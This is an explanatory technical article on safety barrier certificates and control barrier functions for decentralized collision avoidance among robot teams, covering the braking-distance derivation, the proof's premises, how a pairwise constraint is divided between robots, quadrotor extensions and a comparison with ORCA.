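# Safety barrier certificates for decentralized collision avoidance among many robots

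## Background: how a barrier function keeps a robot out of forbidden states

A safety barrier certificate is a set of limits on the commands that a team of mobile robots may carry out. If the robots start far enough apart, move as the mathematical model assumes, and keep every command within the limits, then provably no two of them collide. Control engineers developed these certificates in the mid-2010s for teams whose controllers handled a task, such as holding a formation or covering an area, but did not rule out collisions.

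Before barrier certificates, multirobot systems usually avoided collisions with a hand-made routine that took over whenever two robots came close. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017) explain in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* that as the robots crowd together, this routine runs most of the time and the task stalls. A certificate leaves the task controller running and changes its commands only when a collision is close enough to require it.

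The mathematics is the same for one robot as for a team, so one robot facing one wall is enough to show how it works.

### State, control input and safe set

A robot's state is the list of numbers that describes it at a given moment, here its position and velocity. The control input, or command, is the quantity its controller can set directly. Most work on barrier certificates for robot teams uses the double integrator model, in which the command sets acceleration, acceleration changes velocity, and velocity changes position. The model ignores wheels, motors and friction but includes inertia, so a moving robot needs room to stop once its acceleration has an upper limit (the actuator limit).

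In an even simpler model, the single integrator, the command sets velocity directly, so a robot can stop instantly. Wang and colleagues chose the double integrator because robots without acceleration limits could avoid every collision by setting their velocities to zero. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, criticizes some published demonstrations of safe controllers for using only systems that can stop instantly, where a naive geometric rule would also have prevented the collisions. Success on a single integrator is therefore weak evidence that a controller will keep a robot with momentum safe.

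Engineers define which states are safe by choosing a function h and counting a state x as safe when h(x) ≥ 0. These states make up the safe set, whose boundary lies where h(x) = 0. Engineers must then prove that the set is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. Most of the difficulty is in choosing h, because it is easy to write down a set that looks safe but that no controller could keep the robot inside.

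### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at 2 m/s and can speed up or brake by at most 1 m/s². Let d be its distance to the wall in metres, v its speed toward the wall, and u its commanded acceleration, which is negative when the robot brakes.

The obvious choice, h = d, does not guarantee safety because it measures only the distance to the wall and ignores the robot's speed. Braking from speed v at rate a takes v²/(2a) metres, so a robot moving at 2 m/s with a maximum braking rate of 1 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop. One metre from the wall, h = 1, which counts as safe, but even at full braking the robot hits the wall about 0.6 seconds later, still moving at 1.4 m/s.

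*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses nearly the same example and distinguishes two defects. The first, described above, is that the set contains states from which no available command prevents a crash. The second is that the rate of change of d is −v, which does not contain u, so a rule about how fast d may shrink does not limit the robot's next command. The command appears only in the second derivative (control theorists say that h has relative degree two). A single integrator, where the robot commands v directly, has neither defect.

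The repair is to subtract the braking distance:

h = d − v²/2

At 2 m/s, the robot must now be at least 2 metres from the wall to count as safe, so the state one metre from the wall has h = −1 and is outside the set. From any state inside the set, full braking stops the robot at or before the wall. The safe set is now smaller because it excludes some states in which the robot has not yet touched anything.

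### The barrier condition

Full braking is one way to stay in the new set, but a robot that always brakes does no work. A control barrier function (CBF) gives a rule for which other commands are acceptable at each moment:

dh/dt ≥ −κ(h)

Here κ, which many papers write as α, is a continuous, strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0. The simplest choice is κ(h) = γh with a constant γ. If γ is 1 per second, h may fall at up to 4 metres per second when it is 4 metres, at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres, and not at all when it is zero. Because the permitted rate shrinks with h, h can decay toward zero but cannot cross it. It is never less than h(0)e^(−γt), which stays positive if h(0) is positive.

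Outside the set, h is negative, so −κ(h) is positive and the condition forces h to rise. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, count this as a practical advantage, because noise and modelling errors can push a real machine over a boundary that the ideal machine would never cross.

The definition needs one more ingredient, which is that the rule must be possible to follow. Suppose the state changes as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the system drifts with no command and g how the command acts on it. Then h is a control barrier function if, at every state in a region containing the safe set,

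the largest value of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) over all allowed u is at least −κ(h(x)).

The expression on the left is dh/dt expanded by the chain rule, so the definition requires that at least one allowed command always meet the condition. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) proved the central theorem. If a controller always picks such a command, and its output varies smoothly enough with the state (Lipschitz continuity), then the safe set is forward invariant. The proof rests on what happens at the boundary, where h and κ(h) are both zero and the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0. A theorem Mitio Nagumo published in the 1940s shows that this is exactly what keeps a system from leaving a set. The 2019 overview adds the requirement, missing from the earlier statement, that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary.

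Conversely, if the safe set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the system inside it, then h satisfies the barrier condition for some κ. Older versions of the condition were stricter and required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. For the robot and the wall, dh/dt = −v(1 + u), so the older rule would require full braking whenever the robot moved toward the wall, even from a kilometre away.

With the newer rule and γ = 1, the condition −v(1 + u) ≥ −h rearranges to u ≤ h/v − 1. At 2 m/s this gives:

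| Distance to wall | h | Limit on the command |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4 | u ≤ 1: no restriction |
| 4 m | 2 | u ≤ 0: no speeding up |
| 3 m | 1 | u ≤ −0.5: brake at half force or more |
| 2 m | 0 | u ≤ −1: full braking |
| 1 m | −1 | u ≤ −1.5: beyond the robot's brakes |

The rows are separate snapshots at the same speed. A robot that follows the rule from 6 metres out starts slowing by the 4-metre mark and reaches the 2-metre mark at well under 2 m/s. In every row where h is zero or more, full braking meets the condition, so this h is a control barrier function for a robot with these brakes. Kim stresses the difference between a candidate and a valid barrier function, which matters here because h = d and h = d − v²/2 are both candidates, but only the second is valid under the actuator limit.

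Papers on robot teams usually write the same boundary with a square root, as h = √(2ad) − v, where a is the braking limit. *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* (2024) traces the square root to the minimum stopping distance of a particle approaching a barrier. This form and d − v²/2 give the same boundary for a robot that is closing in. When the robot backs away, every speed is safe under the square-root form, whereas a fast retreat can count as unsafe under d − v²/2. The pairwise barrier function for two robots also uses the square root, with the gap between them in place of the distance to the wall.

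### The safety filter

The barrier condition usually leaves a whole range of acceptable commands, and something has to pick one. The nominal controller, which pursues the task and may ignore collisions, proposes a command. A safety filter sits between it and the motors. If the proposal meets the barrier condition, the filter passes it on unchanged; otherwise it substitutes the nearest command that does. Stated as an optimization, the filter chooses u to

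minimize ‖u − u_nominal‖² subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −κ(h(x)),

with u inside the actuator limits. This is a quadratic program (QP), meaning a squared cost with linear constraints. If the nominal controller for the wall-bound robot simply holds 2 m/s, it proposes u = 0. Six metres out, the filter lets that through. At 3 metres it outputs −0.5. Had the nominal controller already been braking at 0.8 m/s² there, the filter would have changed nothing.

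The constraint is linear in the command u, even though h contains v², because the robot measures its state before it solves the problem. By then f, g, h and the gradient of h are known numbers, and the only unknown is u, which is multiplied by a number and never squared. This depends on dynamics in which the command enters linearly, as it does for the double integrator. For a robot on a floor, the command is an acceleration with two components, and each constraint restricts it to one side of a straight line in the plane of possible accelerations. Several constraints, together with the actuator limits, leave a polygon, and the filter finds the point in it closest to the nominal command.

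Computers solve such problems very quickly. The 2019 overview describes a filter running on a rebuilt Segway's small onboard computer, which took 0.4 milliseconds per solution on average. The researchers commanded the Segway to lean past its 15-degree limit. With the filter on, it stayed within the limit, and it stayed upright after a kick that toppled it when the filter was off.

The polygon can also be empty. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues note that the standard QP may have no solution when safety constraints and actuator limits conflict (*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, 2026). This never happens with one wall and a well-chosen h, but it isn't ruled out when a robot has neighbors on several sides.

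### Where the idea came from

Barrier certificates began as a way to check finished designs. In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* used them to prove that a system can never enter an unsafe region. Most methods at the time computed every state the system could reach, which is hard for nonlinear systems. Prajna and Jadbabaie instead looked for a function B that is zero or less at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increasing where B = 0. B then cannot become positive along any trajectory from a starting state, which proves the system safe without computing any trajectories.

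Such a certificate can be used to verify a controller, but not to choose a command. In 2007, Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer added the control input to the definition but kept the strict requirement that h never decrease. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, by Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, introduced the version used today in 2014 by relaxing that requirement and putting the result into a quadratic program. In their simulation, a car that wants to travel at 24 m/s comes up behind one doing about 14 m/s, with braking and acceleration limited to 0.3 times gravity. With a barrier based only on the required following distance, the controller kept that distance but commanded wheel forces beyond the limits. After the researchers added a second barrier that included braking distance, the car stayed within both the distance and force limits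 by braking earlier and staying further back, as the robot does at the wall.

A year later, Borrmann, Wang and colleagues (2015) extended the method to many robots in *Control Barrier Certificates for Safe Swarm Behavior*. They modelled each member of a swarm as a double integrator, built the barrier constraints into an optimization-based controller, and tested it in simulation and on real mobile robots. Dimitra Panagou and two coauthors had already published a multi-agent method with related functions in 2013, but the 2015 paper added a filter that changes the robots' own commands as little as possible. The method has hardly changed since. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), a paper on composing controllers from parts, states the same condition and the same QP.

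### One computer or many

Borrmann and colleagues gave a centralized and a decentralized version of their certificate, and most of the later work concerns the decentralized one. In the centralized version, one computer collects the state of every robot, solves a single QP for the whole team and sends the commands back. For 100 robots on a floor, the QP has 200 unknowns and 4,950 constraints, one for each pair of robots, and the computer must solve it before the robots have moved far. Wang and colleagues start from this version because it shows what information the proof requires, but they judge that it scales poorly, reacts slowly and becomes fragile as the team grows. In the decentralized version, each robot uses what it can sense locally to solve its own QP, with two unknowns and one constraint for each robot nearby. Each computation is small, and the team doesn't depend on a central machine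 that could fail. But a neighbor, unlike a wall, also accelerates, so the constraint for a pair of robots contains both of their commands. Each robot controls only its own command, so the two need a rule, fixed in advance, for how much of the constraint each must satisfy by itself.

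## The pairwise certificate and the assumptions behind its proof

Wang and colleagues derive the constraint that two robots divide between them by extending the braking-distance argument from a wall to a second robot. A robot approaching a wall must brake to a stop, but two robots approaching each other only have to reduce their closing speed to zero, and both may still be moving when they do.

### From braking distance to a barrier function

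Let d be the distance between robots i and j, D_s the safety distance they must keep, and α_i and α_j their acceleration limits. Only the component of their relative velocity along the line joining them can cause a collision, because the perpendicular component rotates that line without changing d. Let c be the speed at which this component shrinks d.

If both robots accelerate away from each other as hard as they can, c falls at the rate α_i + α_j. It reaches zero after c/(α_i + α_j) seconds, and in that time the gap shrinks by c²/(2(α_i + α_j)). The robots keep their safety distance if

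d − c²/(2(α_i + α_j)) ≥ D_s

which is the same as c ≤ √(2(α_i + α_j)(d − D_s)). Robots that are moving apart need no limit. Since the rate of change of d is −c, both cases fit into one function:

h_ij = √(2(α_i + α_j)(d − D_s)) + dd/dt

The square root is the highest closing speed the pair can still cancel in time. So h_ij is the margin, in metres per second, between that speed and the actual closing speed.

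The formula assumes that the two robots cooperate, because the sum α_i + α_j includes the full braking of both. For an obstacle, Wang and colleagues keep only the robot's own limit α_i under the square root and assume that the obstacle stands still or moves at constant velocity.

### The linear constraint and the centralized QP

The barrier condition from the single-robot case applies to each pair. Wang and colleagues choose κ(h) = γh³, so the condition is dh_ij/dt ≥ −γh_ij³. The cubic function allows a faster approach than the linear choice γh when the margin is large, and a slower one when it is small.

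Write Δp, Δv and Δu for the position, velocity and acceleration of robot i minus those of robot j. Differentiating h_ij and multiplying by d gives

−Δp·Δu ≤ b_ij, where

b_ij = γh_ij³d + ‖Δv‖² − (Δp·Δv)²/d² + (α_i + α_j)(Δp·Δv)/√(2(α_i + α_j)(d − D_s))

The term with γ is the allowance for the remaining margin. The next two terms add up to the square of the sideways speed, which is never negative and loosens the constraint because sideways motion carries the robots apart. The last term is negative when the robots approach, because the closing speed they can still cancel falls as the gap shrinks.

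As with the wall, the constraint is linear in the command. It can be written as A_ij u ≤ b_ij, where u lists the accelerations of the whole team. The row A_ij has −Δp in the entries for robot i, Δp in the entries for robot j and zeros elsewhere. Together, these constraints form the safety barrier certificate.

The centralized safety filter then chooses u to

minimize Σ_i ‖u_i − û_i‖² subject to A_ij u ≤ b_ij for every pair,

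with each component of u_i between −α_i and α_i. Here û_i is the command that robot i's nominal controller proposes.

### A head-on pair

Two robots drive straight at each other along one axis, each at 1 m/s, so they close at 2 m/s. Both can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s², and D_s is 0.5 metres. Together they can reduce the closing speed by 2 m/s every second, so they need one second and one metre to cancel it. The boundary h = 0 therefore lies at d = 1.5 metres. With γ = 1, the constraint gives the following limits at this closing speed:

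| Distance d | h (m/s) | Combined braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 2 | none |
| 2.75 m | 1 | 0.33 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0.45 | 1.54 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0 | 2 m/s²: both brake fully |
| 1 m | −0.59 | 3.03 m/s²: beyond their brakes |

At 1.5 metres the general formula gives the same answer. The margin is zero and there is no sideways motion, so only the last term remains, and b_ij = 2 × (−3)/2 = −3. The constraint −1.5(u_i − u_j) ≤ −3 then requires u_i − u_j ≥ 2. With acceleration limits of 1 m/s², both robots must brake fully to satisfy it.

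The function h depends only on relative motion, so the table would be unchanged if one robot stood still and the other approached at 2 m/s. When they were 1.5 metres apart, the standing robot would have to accelerate away at 1 m/s² while the other braked. A second later, both would be driving in the same direction at 1 m/s, half a metre apart. This manoeuvre is possible only if the standing robot has free space behind it.

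### The safety theorem and its proof

Wang and colleagues call the team safe if h_ij ≥ 0 for every pair at all times. This implies that no two robots are closer than D_s, because the square root in h_ij has no real value below that distance. They prove that the team is safe if it starts with h_ij ≥ 0 for every pair and its commands satisfy every pairwise constraint from then on.

Commands that satisfy the certificate satisfy the barrier condition for every pair of robots. The general theorem on barrier functions then implies that each pair's state never leaves its safe set. The team's safe set is the intersection of all the pairwise safe sets, so the team's state never leaves it either. The argument also covers the decentralized version, as long as the two robots' shares add up to the whole pairwise constraint.

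The proof relies mostly on a general theorem that Wang and colleagues take from *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016). The theorem requires a continuously differentiable h and a controller whose output is Lipschitz continuous in the state. The pairwise certificate does not automatically meet either requirement.

The square root in h_ij makes differentiability a problem because its slope grows without bound as d approaches D_s. The command may also not be continuous, because it is the solution to an optimization problem. Xu and colleagues proved that a QP's solution is Lipschitz continuous when the QP has a single barrier constraint and no actuator limits, but a robot team has many constraints and needs actuator limits. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (2023) gives broader conditions under which such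 controllers are Lipschitz continuous, and also covers cases where they are discontinuous. *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that commands from a QP solved step by step may change abruptly.

A later proof, in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026), avoids both difficulties by assuming that every pair starts with h strictly above zero. As long as h > 0 and d > D_s, h is differentiable and decreases at a rate of at most γh³. It therefore stays at or above h(0)/√(1 + 2γh(0)²t), which never reaches zero.

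The remaining step is to show that d cannot reach D_s while h is still positive. At that instant the square root would be zero, so h would equal the rate of change of d. If h were positive, d would be increasing, which is impossible when d has just fallen to D_s. The constraints have to hold only at almost every instant of the actual motion, so the commands may jump.

This proof does not cover the boundary, where h = 0. The head-on pair is on the boundary at exactly 1.5 metres, and under full braking it reaches D_s one second later with zero closing speed. The last term of b_ij then becomes zero divided by zero. In practice, a slightly larger D_s avoids this, and Wu and colleagues add 5 centimetres in their filter.

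### What the proof assumes

Together, the theorem and the model behind it rest on six premises. Any one of them can fail while the other five hold, as the head-on pair shows:

| Premise | How it can fail by itself |
|---|---|
| The robots start in the safe set. | They start 1 m apart, already closing at 2 m/s. Full braking by both cannot keep them 0.5 m apart. |
| Every robot meets its constraints. | At 1.5 m one robot brakes fully and the other holds its speed. After 0.6 seconds they are at the safety distance, still closing at 1.4 m/s. |
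| A command that meets all the constraints always exists. | A third robot comes up behind one of the two, which now has to brake for one neighbor and speed up for the other. |
| The robots know the relevant states exactly and at once. | Their position readings are 0.1 seconds old, so the gap is 0.2 m smaller than they calculate. |
| The motion model is right. | The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the gap shrinks by 0.4 m before the robots slow down. |
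| h is a valid barrier function. | The designer uses h = d − D_s, which counts a gap of 1 m as safe at any speed. |

The certificate can bring robots that start outside the safe set back toward it only if they can carry out the commands that the barrier condition requires. The condition forces h to rise whenever it is negative. Xu and colleagues proved that under this condition a system outside the safe set returns toward it, and that a small persistent disturbance only enlarges the set in which the system settles. Wang and colleagues cite this property as a remedy when the constraints fail. The head-on pair can never carry out the required commands when h is negative, because the robots are already closing too fast to brake in the remaining space, and the required braking exceeds 2 m/s² whatever that space is. When the robots are closer than D_s, h_ij is undefined. The certificate can still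 correct a violation when the robots have braking power to spare, for example because the designer entered acceleration limits below the real ones.

**The existence of a command.** The proof assumes that each robot has a command that meets its share of the constraint. Wu and colleagues prove that this holds for a single pair whenever d > D_s and h ≥ 0. If h ≥ 0, the closing speed is at most the square-root term in h, so the last term of the constraint never requires more combined braking than α_i + α_j, and the other terms only reduce the braking required.

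The guarantee no longer holds with three robots, because each pairwise function is computed as if the middle robot could use its full braking for that pair, and it cannot brake fully in two opposite directions at once. Wu and colleagues construct a state in which all three pairwise margins are positive, yet every possible set of commands brings two of the robots too close. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) gives an exact test of whether any joint command meets all the constraints. The test checks whether the constraints can be weighted so that their sum requires more than all the robots can deliver. If no such weighting exists, the team has a joint command, but only for that instant, so the test has to run again at the next state. Wang and colleagues recognized in 2017 that the QP could have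 no solution as the swarm grew, and they added a braking mode for that case.

The proof treats time as continuous, but a real filter solves its QP at intervals and holds the command in between. Wu and colleagues use intervals of 0.05 seconds in their simulations and do not bound the effect of holding the command. Two robots closing at 2 m/s come 10 centimetres closer during each interval.

The proof models each robot as a double integrator, but most ground robots have wheels and cannot accelerate sideways. A common workaround is to control a point slightly ahead of the wheels, because that point can move in any direction. *Density-Driven Area Coverage for Nonholonomic Multi-Robot Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2026) points out that a barrier on this look-ahead point does not by itself protect the robot's body. The designer has to increase the safety distance by each robot's offset.

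The robot must also be agile enough for its look-ahead point to behave like a double integrator. Wu and colleagues consider a point 0.1 m ahead that should accelerate at up to 1 m/s² along each axis. They calculate that a robot driving at up to 1 m/s and turning at up to 2 rad/s must be capable of an angular acceleration of about 34 rad/s².

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, argue that h_ij is a valid barrier function if the commands satisfy the constraints. This reasoning is backwards, because a designer has to know that an allowed command exists at every state in the set before relying on a controller to find one. The proof by Wu and colleagues shows that such a command exists for a single pair, provided that the acceleration limits in the formula are no larger than the real ones.

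An overstated braking limit can be hard to notice when γ is small. Wu and colleagues simulated a heavy drone flying toward a person who walked straight at it, and gave its filter the braking limit of a stronger drone. With γ = 1, the filter's constraint became impossible to satisfy in only 1% of the encounters. With γ = 30, this happened in every encounter, and in 48% of them the drone came closer to the person than the required distance. A small γ makes the drone brake early, so it seldom needs the braking power it lacks. With the correct limit, neither problem occurred at any value of γ.

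### Tests on simulated and real robots

Wang and colleagues tested the certificate on a task designed to cause collisions. They spaced 20 simulated robots evenly around a circle and gave each a nominal controller that drove it straight to the opposite side, so without a filter all of them would have met in the middle. With the centralized certificate, the robots slowed down, moved past one another and reached the other side without a collision.

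With the decentralized certificate, all the robots also got across, but more slowly. The last published snapshot is from time step 1,000 for the centralized run and step 5,000 for the decentralized one. The comparison is rough, because the robots in the decentralized run also had different controller gains.

The decentralized version has the advantage in computing time. Wang and colleagues measured the time per control step on a laptop with a 2.6 GHz processor, counting only pairs of robots near enough to matter:

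| Certificate | 20 robots | 60 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 11.8 ms | 28.8 ms | 238.3 ms |
| Decentralized | 6.00 ms | 5.99 ms | 8.05 ms |

The decentralized computation time hardly changes with the size of the team, whereas the centralized version allows only about four updates per second at 100 robots. Two robots closing at 2 m/s would come 48 centimetres closer during one centralized computation, nearly the whole safety distance in the head-on example. They would come 1.6 centimetres closer during a decentralized computation, which takes 8.05 milliseconds.

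In the physical test, eight Khepera III robots (small two-wheeled research robots) swapped places in a confined area under the decentralized certificate. A conversion layer approximated their wheeled motion by a double integrator. All eight reached their targets within about 15 seconds without colliding. In another experiment, five of the robots drove in formation past fixed obstacles, and the formation deformed near them as the filter changed the robots' commands.

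The simulation and the experiment test different assumptions. The simulated robots are modeled as double integrators that know every state exactly, so the simulation could not reveal errors in the motion model or the sensing. It did test whether the QP remained feasible when many robots were close together. The Khepera runs are evidence that the approximate motion model and the real measurements were good enough at the speeds and on the floor used in the experiment.

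Neither kind of test can replace the theorem, because each run follows a single trajectory, while the theorem covers every starting state in the safe set. A run without a collision also doesn't prove that every robot always had a valid command, since a robot without one may have avoided a collision by chance.

Such moments do occur in larger test series. Wu and colleagues simulated eight robots with barriers of the same form in a warehouse with four people who ignored the robots. In 22 of 100 episodes, each 40 seconds long, at least one pair came closer than its required distance. With the filter off, this happened in all 100. Across their scenarios, every violation occurred within a second after a robot faced constraints that it could meet individually but not together.

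### Quadrotors

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Certificate-Based Maneuvers for Teams of Quadrotors Using Differential Flatness*, extended the certificates to quadrotors, which are small four-propeller aircraft. A quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so a double integrator describes it poorly. They used a model in which the command sets the fourth derivative of position. A known transformation converts any sufficiently smooth path in that model into thrust and tilt.

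The safe region also changes shape. The air that one quadrotor pushes down can destabilize another below it, so the aircraft need more vertical than horizontal distance. For a pair whose positions differ by Δx, Δy and Δz, the barrier function is

h_ij = Δx⁴ + Δy⁴ + (Δz/c)⁴ − D_s⁴

where c now stands for a vertical stretching factor. The researchers found it by flying one quadrotor over another and noting the separation at which the lower one became unstable. Because this h contains only positions, the command first appears in its fourth derivative. The barrier condition therefore combines h with its first four derivatives, and a safe start requires three further inequalities on those derivatives besides h ≥ 0.

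For this model they proved that a joint command meeting all the pairwise constraints exists for any number of quadrotors that have not yet collided. Constraints can be impossible to meet together only if some weighted combination of their directions is zero. Here every weighted combination is the gradient of a convex function that has its minimum only where quadrotors coincide, so it cannot be zero while they are apart.

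The proof allows commands of any size, but real propellers have limits. To keep the commands within those limits, the researchers slow the reference path whenever an aircraft falls behind it. In a simulation of two quadrotors passing each other, this reduced the largest tilt from 70 to 25 degrees and the peak thrust from 2.8 to 1.2 times the thrust needed to hover. They did not formally prove that the method always respects the actuator limits, leaving that to future work.

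In the flight tests, a motion-capture system tracked five palm-sized Crazyflie quadrotors 50 times per second. With a safety distance of 25 centimetres, one quadrotor flew through the other four in 3.4 seconds while they hovered in formation, and later flew through them as they circled. In *LEARN* (2025), a neural network that steers quadrotors replaces the nominal controller, and a filter using the original pairwise certificate, with its acceleration limit and safety distance, corrects the network's commands in the same way.

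## Dividing a collision constraint between two robots

Written out for robots i and j, the pairwise constraint is

−Δp·u_i + Δp·u_j ≤ b_ij

Robot i can calculate b_ij but chooses only u_i. Both robots solve their QPs at the same time, so neither knows which acceleration the other will choose. The same acceleration by robot i may be safe if robot j brakes and unsafe if robot j speeds up, so robot i cannot check the joint constraint by itself.

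### Two local constraints that add up to the joint one

The remedy is to replace the joint constraint with two constraints that each contain one command:

−Δp·u_i ≤ b_i and Δp·u_j ≤ b_j, where b_i + b_j = b_ij.

Adding the two inequalities gives the joint constraint, so it holds whenever both robots satisfy their own constraints. This argument uses only the sum of b_i and b_j, so any division is safe in theory, even one that leaves all the braking to one robot. The guarantee requires both robots to comply and to use the same division.

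Two robots can collide if each takes responsibility for the whole constraint, as Jankovic and Santillo (2020) show in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*. When b_ij is negative, the pair has to brake, and if each robot does all the braking, they only brake more than necessary. When b_ij is positive, it limits how much the pair can speed up toward each other, and each robot may use the full allowance, so together they can exceed it.

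When the head-on pair is 3.2 metres apart and closing at 2 m/s, with γ = 1, the joint constraint lets the two robots speed up toward each other by a total of 0.91 m/s². If each applies the whole constraint to itself and assumes that the other holds its speed, each may speed up by 0.91 m/s², so their combined 1.82 m/s² is twice the permitted total. In a simulation by Jankovic and Santillo, two robots on crossing paths collided in this way even though they recalculated their commands every 50 milliseconds. They violated the constraint while both were speeding up.

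### Equal and proportional shares

The simplest division gives each robot half of b_ij. *Distributed Event-Triggered Distance-Based Formation Control for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) still uses it. When the head-on pair is 2 metres apart, b_ij is about −3.08 and the combined braking requirement is 1.54 m/s², so each robot must brake at 0.77 m/s². Both can brake at 1 m/s², so both can comply.

Now suppose one robot can brake at 1.5 m/s² and the other at only 0.5 m/s². The limits still add up to 2 m/s², so h_ij and b_ij are the same as before. An equal split requires 0.77 m/s² from each robot, which is more than the second can deliver. At this closing speed, an equal share exceeds the second robot's braking limit at every distance below about 2.4 metres, although the pair could avoid a collision from 1.5 metres if both braked fully.

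Wang and colleagues instead make the shares proportional to the acceleration limits:

b_i = α_i/(α_i + α_j) · b_ij and b_j = α_j/(α_i + α_j) · b_ij

At 2 metres, the agile robot must now brake at 1.16 m/s² and the slow one at 0.39 m/s², which both can do. In general, the joint constraint never requires more combined braking than α_i + α_j inside the safe set. Robot i's share of that is at most α_i, so the constraint for a single pair never requires either robot to exceed its own limit. At the boundary of the safe set, both robots reach full braking at the same moment.

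In 2016, Wang and colleagues tested shares based on acceleration limits with three small Khepera III robots, which could accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and one larger Magellan Pro, limited to 0.5 m/s². In each Khepera-Magellan pair, the Khepera's share was 80% and the Magellan's was 20%. The four robots had to swap places across the diagonals of a rectangle. The Kheperas turned aside while the Magellan kept moving forward, and all four reached their targets without colliding. Later work also bases shares on broader measures of capability, auctions and learned rules.

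### Three ways to divide the constraint

The acceleration limits determine each robot's share, but not which quantity the robots should divide. The 2016 paper compares three strategies. In all of them, robot i knows γ and its own acceleration limit, and measures its neighbor's relative position and velocity.

| Strategy | Divided in proportion to the limits | Assigned to the robot whose motion causes it | Further information robot i needs |
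|---|---|---|---|
| A | The permitted fall in h, γh³ | All other change in h | Its own velocity and α_j |
| B | All of b_ij | Nothing | α_j |
| C | The terms of b_ij with γ and with the acceleration limits | The effect of sideways motion | Its own velocity and an estimate of α_j |

Strategy A makes each robot responsible for the change in h that its own motion causes, and divides only the rate at which h is allowed to fall. That rate is small near the boundary, so how it is divided has little effect. In the example with unequal brakes, both robots drive at 1 m/s and contribute equally to the closing speed. Strategy A then requires braking of 0.75 m/s² from the agile robot and 0.79 m/s² from the slow one, which again exceeds the slow robot's limit.

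Wang and colleagues used strategy B, the proportional split described above, in their 2017 paper. In 2016 they preferred strategy C, which gives the same result for a head-on pair because there is no sideways motion. Sideways motion between the robots loosens the joint constraint. Strategy C gives each robot the part of this loosening that its own velocity contributes, so a stationary robot gets none.

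The 2016 paper lists strategy C as needing no information about the neighbor's parameters. This is slightly misleading, because α_j appears in the strategy's formula. The advantage of strategy C is that a robot can safely replace α_j with a low estimate.

### Estimating a neighbor's acceleration limit

Underestimating a neighbor's braking limit changes how the constraint is divided. Suppose the slow robot assumes that its agile neighbor can brake at only 0.5 m/s², while the agile robot knows the slow robot's exact limit. The slow robot then assigns itself 1/2 of the constraint and the agile robot assigns itself 3/4, for a total of 5/4.

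A total above one is harmless for the term that requires braking, because the robots just brake more than they need to. It would be dangerous for the sideways term, which loosens the constraint. Under strategy B, the two robots would together count 5/4 of the sideways term, so their local constraints could permit more than the joint one. Under strategy C, the sideways contributions still add up exactly because they aren't multiplied by an estimated fraction. The γ term may also be counted more than once, but this only has the same effect as a larger γ. Wang and colleagues proved that a pair using strategy C stays safe as long as neither robot overestimates the other's limit.

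They propose that each robot learn its neighbor's limit as follows:

1. Start with a low value, α_min, as the estimate α_ij.
2. Estimate the neighbor's current acceleration from sensor measurements, for example with a Kalman filter, which combines noisy readings with a motion model.
3. If this acceleration exceeds α_ij, raise α_ij gradually toward it. Otherwise leave α_ij unchanged.

A low estimate of a neighbor's acceleration limit makes a robot keep more distance. When the slow robot assumes a limit of 0.5 m/s² instead of 1.5 m/s², it places the boundary of the safe set at 2.5 metres instead of 1.5 metres and has to brake earlier. The estimate improves only if the neighbor accelerates hard while the robot is observing it.

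Wang and colleagues state that the procedure never overestimates a neighbor's acceleration limit. This is true only if the measured acceleration never exceeds the real limit. Noisy measurements can make the estimate too high, and the procedure never lowers it.

The robots do not have to agree on γ either. If their values differ, the pair behaves as if both used the average, weighted by their acceleration limits. With limits of 1.5 and 0.5 m/s² and γ values of 1 and 5, the common value is 2. A designer can give robots different γ values to set priorities. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, a robot with a larger γ drove straight to its goal while the other moved around it, which they compare to traffic giving way to an ambulance.

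### Reciprocal velocity obstacles

Robots shared the work of avoiding a collision before barrier certificates existed. The best-known method is ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), which Jur van den Berg and three coauthors described in *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011). It works with velocities instead of accelerations. For each neighbor, a robot calculates the velocity obstacle, which is the set of relative velocities that would lead to a collision within a chosen time if both kept their velocities constant. The robot then finds the smallest change that takes the current relative velocity out of the obstacle, and makes at least half of that change itself.

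The proof again adds two local constraints. If each robot contributes half of the change, their relative velocity leaves the velocity obstacle, and they cannot collide within the chosen time if they keep their new velocities. As with the certificate, both robots must follow the rule, and each must have a velocity that satisfies its constraints for all neighbors at once.

The main difference is the motion model. Wang and colleagues object that velocity obstacles assume constant velocities and unlimited acceleration, which makes them unsuitable for fast manoeuvres. When the head-on pair is 2 metres apart, the smallest change in relative velocity that keeps the robots half a metre apart is 0.5 m/s, mostly sideways, or 0.25 m/s for each robot. ORCA assumes this change happens instantly. With an acceleration limit of 1 m/s², it takes a quarter of a second. By then the robots are about half a metre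 closer, and the change calculated at 2 metres is no longer large enough.

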